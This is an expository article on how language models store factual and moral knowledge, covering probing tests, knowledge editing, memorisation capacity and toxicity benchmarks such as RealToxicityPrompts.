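# Factual and moral knowledge in large language models, and its use against toxic output

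## What language models store, and how toxic text is measured

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or next pieces of text. Although it receives no list of facts or rules for good conduct during training, a large enough model will usually name a country's capital correctly and tends to rate helping a stranger above robbing one. It also learns insults, slurs and threats from the same text, and sometimes produces them without being asked. Since about 2019, researchers have studied how much factual knowledge a model learns from prediction alone, and whether it also learns common judgements of right and wrong. If it does, those judgements might help keep abuse out of the model's output.

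### Learning to predict text

Much of the early work used BERT, which Google released in 2018, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. BERT was trained to fill in blanks, and GPT-2 was trained to continue a text from left to right. For the sentence "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", BERT might have to predict "Black" from the words on both sides of it, including "Sea", while GPT-2 would have to predict it from only "The Danube flows into the".

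Both models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each gap they give every token in their vocabulary a probability. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens. To train it, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and had the network predict the originals. They replaced most of the chosen tokens (80%) with a blank marker, swapped 10% for random tokens and left 10% alone, because the text that people later give the model has no blanks in it. GPT-2's task is plainer. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model simply predicts the next word from all the words before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

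p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A language model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating these steps. This process is called decoding.

Training uses a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually appears in the text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if p was 0.5 and 4.61 if p was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers in which it stores everything it learns, so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller. BERT came in versions with 110 million and 340 million parameters, and GPT-2 in versions with 117 million to 1.5 billion. The penalty is calculated the same way for false or vicious sentences in the training text as for true and kind ones.

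This long first stage on general text is called pretraining. BERT was pretrained on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, and GPT-2 on 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers then usually fine-tune the network, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) dates this two-stage routine to 2018. Fine-tuning takes little computation by comparison. Anyone who started from the pretrained BERT model could reproduce any of Devlin and colleagues' results within an hour on a single Google cloud processor.

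### Where a property sits inside a model

A language model represents a word or a sentence as a list of numbers called an embedding. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, and texts with related meanings tend to lie near each other in that space. A direction is a line through the space along which one property varies, for instance from rude to polite. To measure that property in a text, one multiplies each number in the embedding by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. For example, an embedding of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Higher scores here mean more polite text, so a text with a score of −1.5 would lie towards the rude end.

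The claim that properties correspond to directions in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is far from obvious. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form (some features are approximately directions) from a strong one (nearly all are). *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that the weak form is enough for most practical purposes. However, directions for different properties are seldom at exact right angles, so a push along one usually shifts others a little.

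The standard test for such a property is a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. *LPASS* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which researchers train a simple classifier to predict some characteristic from the network's internal numbers after a given layer. If the probe can tell rude sentences from polite ones that were not in its training data, those numbers contain the information, though the network may not use it when it writes. Activation steering changes the internal numbers along a direction while the model writes, without changing its parameters. If the text then changes in the intended way, the direction has some influence on what the model writes.

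### From facts to norms to restraint

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, tied these matters into one argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Language models retain facts from their training text.
2. They retain the social norms of that text in the same way.
3. A model that can recognise a breach of those norms can help to keep itself, or another model, from writing one.

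Fluency does not guarantee even the facts. GPT-2 wrote smooth paragraphs, and yet OpenAI reported that it sometimes described fires burning under water.

A model that stores facts may still lack moral norms, because text conveys the two differently. Texts that mention where the Danube ends usually say much the same thing, and few writers dispute it. People seldom write that one should not rob strangers, while novels and newspapers are full of robbery. Peng, Li and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* that web text comes from groups with different norms and from people who break norms for fun. A model could therefore hold many facts but judge morals only by word association, so that "kill time" would look nearly as bad as "kill people". Any norms it does hold are those of the people who wrote the text. Schramowski and colleagues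 say that BERT may mirror mainly English-speaking cultures of this century, and that its scores are no guide to what is actually right.

Even if a language model has also learned moral norms, recognising a bad sentence and not writing one are separate skills. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) treats recognition as necessary for avoidance but not sufficient, since a model can only diagnose text that already exists. One could generate many sentences and discard the bad ones, but that is wasteful, and it fails if the model produces only bad ones. The training task poses a more basic difficulty, because after a page of hateful forum posts the most likely next post is another hateful one, and a model that understands the norm very well may be better at predicting it.

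### Toxic text and the wider class of non-normative text

Many researchers score the toxicity of text with the Perspective API, a free online classifier from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a piece of text a score from 0 to 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that tends to drive people out of a discussion. The API also gives separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit language. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study the tool, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. It makes systematic errors, such as giving high scores to harmless sentences that merely name an identity. Jigsaw will shut the API down after December 31, 2026, according to its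 *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Peng and colleagues use "non-normative text" for a larger class that includes all toxic language. It covers text about behaviour that breaks the norms of the relevant group or society, from murder and racist acts to rudeness. Much of this text is not toxic. For example, "He emptied his grandmother's bank account and took the night train" describes a theft in civil words. They use "non-normative" to mean out of line with what a group expects of its members, which is not the same as immoral.

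A filter that works from norms will therefore tend to catch crime fiction along with abuse. The classes are also harder to separate than the definition suggests. A sentence that quotes an insult to condemn it contains toxic words but upholds the norm. Readers need the whole sentence, and sometimes the sentences around it, to tell whether it is condemning the insult or using it.

### RealToxicityPrompts and its two measures

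Models such as GPT-2 were already known to produce abusive text when Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, measured how readily they did so and looked for the cause in the training data. They found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive Reddit forums when it collected them. At least 63,000 documents in the training text had been shared on forums that Reddit has since banned or quarantined.

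Because it was trained on such text, a model gives some probability to a toxic continuation after almost any opening. A harmless opening makes a toxic continuation less likely but does not rule it out, so anyone who samples enough continuations will get one. With no opening at all, the most toxic of 100 texts from GPT-2 scored 0.65 on average. Tone also reinforces itself, because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next, and GPT-2 was good at matching the style of its context. Gehman and colleagues noticed that many of the seemingly innocuous openings that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of".

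RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts, or sentence openings, from an open copy of GPT-2's training data, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to. The researchers scored sentences with the Perspective API and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all. They cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored that half separately. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens. About 22,000 scored as toxic (0.5 or more) and 77,000 as non-toxic.

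Half of the original sentences were toxic by that standard, but fewer than a quarter of the prompts were, so at least about a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must come from sentences that were toxic as a whole. The non-toxic prompts are therefore a harder test than 77,000 harmless openings picked at random from the web.

For each prompt, the model generates 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and the Perspective API scores each one. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

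For example, a model might write only five continuations of the invented prompt "The neighbours met on Sunday to talk about", with toxicity scores of 0.04, 0.11, 0.07, 0.62 and 0.19. The prompt contributes its highest score, 0.62, to the expected maximum toxicity. It counts as 1 towards the toxicity probability because at least one score is above 0.5. Neither measure uses the average of the five scores, about 0.21. If a second prompt had a maximum of 0.30, the expected maximum toxicity over the two prompts would be 0.46 and the toxicity probability would be 0.5.

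The results for five models of the time, as they came out of pretraining:

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Probability, toxic prompts | Probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 (small) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
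| CTRL, Wikipedia mode | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the small GPT-2, but its toxicity figures are practically the same. CTRL is a model that takes a code for the kind of text wanted, and setting it to write like Wikipedia reduced toxicity only a little.

A toxicity probability of 0.48 can arise when far fewer than half of the continuations are toxic. If each continuation had an independent 2.6% chance of scoring 0.5 or more, the chance of at least one among 25 would be 1 − 0.974²⁵, or 0.48. Prompts differ in how risky they are, so the true average rate was probably somewhat higher than 2.6%, but both measures describe the worst case in a batch and are a poor guide to the typical text. For a product with millions of users, the worst case may be the right thing to measure. *GLaM* (2021), which reports the same kind of test on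 a much larger Google model, argues that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem for many applications.

The design has stayed in use longer than the models. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) lists several benchmarks derived from it, including a set of 425,000 prompts in 17 languages.

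Gehman and colleagues also tested ways to make GPT-2 less toxic, and later papers compared their own methods with three of these. A word filter sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swearwords to zero, but it doesn't block hateful sentences made of ordinary words. DAPT (domain-adaptive pretraining), which Gururangan and colleagues developed to fit a model to a field such as biomedicine, continues pretraining on a chosen kind of text, in this case non-toxic web pages. PPLM, which Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Plug and Play Language Models*, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity before each new token. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

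## Factual recall, from BERT's filled blanks to current models

Schramowski and colleagues' argument starts from the claim that language models retain facts, and much of the early evidence for that claim comes from one test. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave BERT and several other models sentences with a missing word and checked whether they could fill in the correct one. They tested the pretrained models without fine-tuning them or giving them any text to look things up in.

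### The LAMA test

The test, called LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The researchers wrote a template by hand for each relation, inserted the subject and left the object blank. The model then ranked about 21,000 words as candidates for "Dante was born in ___". The researchers used only words in every model's vocabulary, because a model with more words to choose from would face a harder task. Every answer had to be a single token, which ruled out "New York". Precision at k is the share of facts for which the right word is among the model's top k.

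The facts came from four sources. Google-RE supplied birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Wikipedia, and T-REx supplied 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. ConceptNet supplied common-sense facts, such as "Ravens can fly". The researchers also took 305 questions from SQuAD, a reading test, and reworded them as sentences with a blank. The table gives precision at 1, in percent, for the larger BERT model.

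| Facts | Number | BERT-large | Supervised system | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 10.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 74.5 | 10.0 | 1.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 23.9 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 24.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 19.2 | – | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 305 | 17.4 | 37.5 | – |

For Google-RE and T-REx, the supervised system was a program trained to extract relations from text. The researchers helped it a lot by giving it sentences that stated the facts and matching up the names. For SQuAD, the supervised system was DrQA, which finds relevant Wikipedia articles and extracts the answer from them. BERT roughly equalled the relation extractor overall but was well behind DrQA.

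With ten guesses per question, BERT-large nearly caught up with DrQA, scoring 57.1% against 63.5%. That score somewhat overstates BERT's knowledge, because its wrong answers were usually of the right type, and ten guesses of the right type will often include the right one. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for example, its top five guesses were Rome, Florence (the correct answer), Naples, Milan and Bologna.

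BERT did very well on one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital. On many-to-many relations, such as which countries have diplomatic ties with each other, it was barely better than a program that always gives the same answer.

### Recall or guesswork

Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what a model knows, because they had not searched for the best templates and another wording worked better for some relations. They compared this sensitivity to wording with that of a conventional database, where a search for "is-working-for" finds nothing if the relation is named "works-for".

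Later searches found better templates. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx at 30.4% with the handwritten templates and 40.4% with ones that a program had found. But many of the better templates worked for the wrong reason. For questions about where a person worked, "x used to work in y" was right 11% of the time and "x was born in y" 40%, because the cities that BERT tends to name after "was born in" happen to be common answers in the test.

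To measure how much of the score came from such luck, Cao and colleagues built a second test, WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations, but within each relation every answer occurs equally often. The distribution of BERT's predictions hardly changed. Its five most frequent answers to each relation made up 52% of its predictions, though the five most common correct answers now covered less than 8% of the facts. Precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The researchers also blanked out the subject, leaving only "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, BERT's predictions still had a correlation above 0.6 with those it made when the subject was included.

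The lower-bound argument therefore fails, because a template can produce a right answer even when the model hasn't stored the fact, as well as miss facts that it has stored. Still, guessing doesn't explain all of BERT's correct answers. A program that always gave the most common answer would score 22.0% on the T-REx facts in LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI. BERT beat that baseline by 8.3 points on T-REx and by 14.8 points on WIKI-UNI.

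Kassner and Schütze (2019) raised a different objection in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They added "not" to the LAMA sentences and found that BERT often gave the same answer, completing both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". On many-to-many relations, BERT-large's first answer was the same for the original and negated sentences 54% of the time. A single misleading word could also change a correct answer. The model completed "Lexus is owned by ___" with "Toyota", but completed "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by ___" with "Microsoft". Misleading words of this kind made BERT-large fail on about 60% of the many-to-one sentences it had previously completed correctly.

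Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in the training text. They trained a BERT model from scratch on invented sentences, half of them negated, and it correctly completed 90% of those it had seen but only 20% of new ones. After fine-tuning on examples labelled true or false, it classified new sentences perfectly. So the network can learn negation, but it did not learn it from predicting missing words. This weakness matters for the LAMA-style prompts that researchers later used to ask BERT for moral words, because a "not" can reverse the judgement.

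The result on one-to-one relations holds up best. Always guessing the same word could not produce both Paris for France and Rome for Italy, and BERT-large was right three times in four. These facts also held up better against Kassner and Schütze's changes. Adding "not" left the first answer the same in only 23% of cases, and adding misleading words made BERT lose 30% of its right answers. BERT had stored associations between particular subjects and objects, but on many-to-many relations there is little sign that it had learned more than which words are common.

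### Where the facts sit

BERT, GPT-2 and their successors are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers with two main parts each. The attention part moves information between the words of a text, and the feed-forward part then processes each position separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the parameters, and Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that they work like a memory:

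FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the list of numbers for the current position. Each row of K is a key, and multiplying x by a key gives a high score if the text so far matches that key's pattern. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each key has a matching row in V, its value, which makes certain next words more likely. The output is the sum of all the values, weighted by how well their keys matched.

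Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and looked up the training sentences that activated each one most. Graduate students found a recognisable pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as texts ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded to subjects such as television programmes. However, a layer combines many values rather than retrieving a single stored fact. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every single value.

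Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a fact enters the calculation. They ran the largest GPT-2 on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown ___" and recorded all its internal numbers. Scrambling the numbers for "The Space Needle" made the answer "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the scrambled run, but restored the original numbers at a single point to see how much of the lost probability came back.

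Across 1,000 facts, scrambling lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the model's internal state at just the last token of the subject's name, in the 15th of 48 layers, raised the probability by 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward parts.

The same researchers then changed individual facts with a method called ROME. It takes the key for a subject, computes a value that makes the model give a new answer (such as Paris for the location of the Space Needle), and slightly changes one feed-forward layer so that the key produces that value. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, GPT-2 gave the intended answer for 99.8% of statements, up from 22.2% before editing.

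That success is weaker evidence about location than it looks. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer succeeded on 99.6% of the same edits, although only 47.2% of them carried over to a paraphrase. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) points out that a successful edit at some location does not show that the location was necessary, or even the best place to edit. The tracing result has held up well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same site in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and in models that fill in text in any order. But edits are often brittle. According to the review in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they can fail when people ask natural questions or make many edits in a row.

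One reason may be that a model stores a fact more than once. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tracked 230 facts across 105 saved training stages of OLMo 3, an open model. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. If all the formats drew on one store, a fact that the model could give in one format should appear in the others as soon as the model could handle them. This didn't happen in 47.9% of the cases they could test.

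In other open models, they found small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one representative test, switching these off cut accuracy in that format by 29 to 89%, but changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats by no more than 8%. This counts against Petroni and colleagues' initial comparison of language models to databases, because a database gives the same answer whatever format the question takes.

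### Answers that a model ranks first but never writes

If a model's recall of a fact depends on how the question is asked, a wrong answer is poor evidence that the fact is missing. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and collected 1,000 answers to each question. They define a model's knowledge for a question as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher.

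An external score uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, including the probability that it answers "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. An internal score comes from a linear probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. When the internal score ranks answers better than any external score, the researchers call this hidden knowledge. They found it in all three models, with an average gap of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

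One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Pairing each of the two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Gemma gave the right answer the higher probability in three of them. The probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight and put "Volvo Buses" first, an answer Gemma had not written in 1,000 attempts.

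In 9% of the questions, the probe likewise ranked the true answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model give the true answer a probability below 1%.

The researchers kept the test facts out of the probe's training data so that it could not learn them there. The probe also could not have relied on a preference for likely answers, because the model gave these answers extremely low probabilities. The researchers did not test larger models because collecting and grading 1,000 answers per question is expensive.

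### Encoding a fact and knowing it

The probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies do not release for their strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, February 2026) introduced a test that needs only the model's answers. Its benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One is that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

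A model encodes the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk if it can reproduce that fact in a setting like the one it was trained on. The researchers give it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where "the Boardwalk" would come and ask it to continue, or they end the passage with a question instead. The model needs to pass only one of these tests. To know the fact, it must pass four tests without the passage: two wordings of a direct question (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two of the reverse question (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model passes a test if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts, are right. The researchers don't let the model reason before answering in the encoding tests, but they measure knowing both with and without reasoning.

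Among the 13 models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25 to 33% without reasoning first, and 11 or 12% when they did reason.

Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A model with an independent 80% chance of passing each test would count as encoding 96% of the facts (at least one pass in two) but as knowing only 41% (four passes in four). Results on questions about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is smaller. The definitions also can't explain the whole gap, because on direct questions alone, GPT-5 still failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded.

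Recall failures are also more common for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, however, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Earlier researchers had mostly attributed errors on rare facts to models not having stored them.

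Reverse questions were also harder, with GPT-5 recalling 74% of encoded facts against 83% for direct questions. This disadvantage disappeared when the models only had to pick the right answer from a list. So they had stored the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk in a form that worked in both directions, but had trouble producing the answer in the direction they had seen less often. These results all concern Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training, and the share of encoded facts may well be lower for less familiar material.

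### What brings a stored fact out

Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not directly know, and only 5 to 20% of those it had not encoded. This benefit is surprising, because a question about where a band first played does not require any reasoning steps. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Even this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Whatever their content, the extra tokens give the network more steps of calculation before it answers.

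Real reasoning helped more than the filler. The model tends to write down related facts as it reasons, and these make the answer easier to reach. When the researchers gave it a short list of those facts and turned reasoning off, most of the benefit remained. But the model may invent some of these facts, and a false one made a false final answer more likely.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that using other languages brings up facts that a model misses in the language of the question. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, reasoning models do not retrieve the knowledge stored in their parameters as well as they could, and that further training can improve this.

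In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) traced many recall failures to the first token of the answer. They gave 16 open models (270 million to 72 billion parameters) the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They counted only answers of two or more tokens, so the models always had to produce part of the answer themselves. The correct first token fixed between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

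Such a hint also gives information away. Someone who hears that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing it. The researchers offered two replies to this objection. First, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, sampled reasoning without any hint also corrected 77% of the errors that the hint corrected. However, it corrected 59% of all the model's errors, so the overlap is only moderately greater than one would expect by chance.

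The second reply is more direct. They took questions for which the right first token was not among the model's leading candidates, and gave the model either that token or a wrong one. The wrong token, such as "L" for London, began an answer of the same type and was about as likely beforehand. If the hint worked only as information, the model should have continued both with equal confidence. In the four models they tested, it was more confident after the right token in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The preference is real but modest, and it seldom helps the model without a hint, because the model is usually even more confident in the wrong answer it would have started.

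*LUMOS* (2026), also from October, is the only one of these studies to compare facts that were in a model's training data with facts that were not. In models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, signs of knowledge that the model failed to express appeared only for facts it had seen, as one would expect if it had stored them. *LUMOS* also finds that the gap between stored and expressed knowledge narrows as models grow. Calderon and colleagues' results for Google's Gemma 3 family are less encouraging. Between 1 and 27 billion parameters, the share of facts that the model had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share it had encoded and could not directly recall rose as high as 40%.

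## How much factual knowledge fits in a model of a given size

Larger models usually recall more facts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), all at Google, measured this effect in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* They took four sizes of T5, a model pretrained to fill in missing stretches of web text, and fine-tuned them to answer questions with no text to consult. The questions came from web searches (Natural Questions and WebQuestions) and quiz leagues (TriviaQA). An answer counted as right only if it matched a reference answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

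| Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra pretraining | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

These scores are too low in absolute terms. The researchers read 150 answers to Natural Questions that the automatic check had marked wrong and found that only 62% were wrong. The rest were rephrasings of the right answer, right answers missing from the reference list, or replies to questions that can't be answered without knowing when they were asked. After correcting for this, they estimated the accuracy at 57.8%.

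Scores rise with size on every set of questions, but they don't show how much a model can hold. Fifty times as many parameters added 7 points on Natural Questions and 21 on TriviaQA, so the apparent growth depends on the questions. More importantly, the 11-billion-parameter model evidently had room for more facts, because extra pretraining raised its TriviaQA score by 10 points with no new parameters (last row of the table). In that pretraining, the model filled in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences.

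### Counting bits

To measure a model's capacity, researchers need to train it on text that contains a precisely known amount of information, and more than the model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, created such text by drawing details at random for invented people and turning each person's details into a short biography.

They counted the information in bits. A choice among k equally likely options contains log₂ k bits, so a coin toss contains one.

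| Detail | Options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.6 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 47.6 (after rounding) |

The biographies also name the city where the person works, but the employer determines the city, so it adds no information. Because the other details are random, a model can't guess a person's university from their birth city, or do well by always naming the most common university, as BERT did with common answers on the LAMA test.

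Partial knowledge also counts. A model that gives probability p to the right option out of k has stored log₂ k + log₂ p bits about that detail. For the university, which has 300 options, that is 8.2 bits if the model is certain of the right one, 7.2 bits if it gives the right one a probability of one half, and 0 bits if that probability is 1 in 300. Allen-Zhu and Li summed these bits over all people and details, added a smaller amount for knowing which names occur at all, and divided the total by the number of parameters. They also proved that a model that gives these probabilities must contain at least about as much information as the total.

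They trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people. When a model had seen each fact 1,000 times, in varied wording, the best result was always at least 2 bits stored per parameter, and no model stored more than 2.3. If the biographies contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned them almost perfectly. It made little difference whether the network was deep and narrow or shallow and wide.

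Models can recall most of the facts counted in this figure when asked about them. The researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and then tested them on the other half. The models could answer questions about nearly as many people as they could write biographies for, and even models filled to capacity lost only a factor of 1.2 in accuracy. The varied wording was essential, because when each person had a single fixed biography, the models stored the details but could answer almost no questions about them.

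Allen-Zhu and Li also removed the feed-forward parts of the network, which Geva and colleagues had described as its memory. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the network still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so the attention parts can evidently store facts too. With only 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward parts reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.

### Exposure, rounding and mixture-of-experts

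Few facts appear 1,000 times in a training text. With 100 exposures, the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter, and other material in the training text can reduce it much further. In one experiment, seven-eighths of the text consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared less than once on average. The models learned practically nothing about these people, but their capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. At 1,000 exposures, it was still 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without those biographies.

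Junk text did no harm when it was repetitive and covered only 1,000 people. Putting a special marker in front of every useful biography removed much of the damage from other junk, cutting the loss of stored knowledge from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. A web address at the top of each page might do the same in real training text, since the model could learn which sites are worth remembering.

Developers often round a model's parameters after training to save memory. The biography models used 16 bits for each parameter. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) had practically no effect on their capacity, so they held about a quarter of the most that 8-bit numbers could hold. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) halved the memory again but reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, a loss of almost two-thirds. Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one rounding method, and suggest that a model trained with rounding in place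 might do better.

A mixture-of-experts model has many feed-forward parts, called experts, in each layer and uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs less computation than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. In a version with 32 experts per layer, only 8.8% of the parameters were active for any one token. Yet its capacity per parameter, counting all parameters, was only 1.3 times lower than an ordinary model's after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. The model therefore stores facts across all its experts, and its total number of parameters is a better guide to its capacity than the number active for each token.

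### Random strings and company records

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained small GPT-2-style models (100,000 to 20 million parameters) on strings of 64 random tokens. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits and each string contained 704. They measured how many bits the trained model's probabilities saved in encoding the strings. As they added strings, this saving rose and then levelled off, and they took the highest value as the model's capacity.

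The two figures measure different things. In the random strings, every token counts as information, and the model only has to continue each string from the tokens before it. In the biographies, only the names and details count. The model also has to learn English sentence patterns and connect a name with an employer however the sentence is worded, which uses parameters without adding to the count. So 3.6 is closer to raw storage capacity, and 2 is closer to the capacity left for facts learned from ordinary language. The training procedures also differed, which may explain part of the gap.

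Neither number is fixed. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with 16-bit training, capacity ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter, depending on the shape of the network. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer models trained to memorise random answers to short equations. In all three studies, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

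Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found the same proportion with real facts. They trained models of up to half a billion parameters to recall entries, such as legal representatives and founding dates, from a table of 10 million companies. They defined capacity as the largest number of facts at which a model still gets at least 95% exactly right. Capacity rose linearly with model size, and a line fitted to their small models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times as large.

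Lu and colleagues also varied the number of epochs, or passes through the data. With fewer than about 35 epochs, the models memorised almost nothing accurately, and the gains levelled off near 1,000 epochs. This fits well with Allen-Zhu and Li's results on exposure.

The models generally saved no space when one fact followed from others. Learning to name a company from its registration number took as much space as learning a new fact, even if the model was also learning to give the number from the name. So did learning the difference between two companies' longitudes, even if the model was also learning both longitudes. The models saved space only on closely related details of the same company, such as its type and the code for that type.

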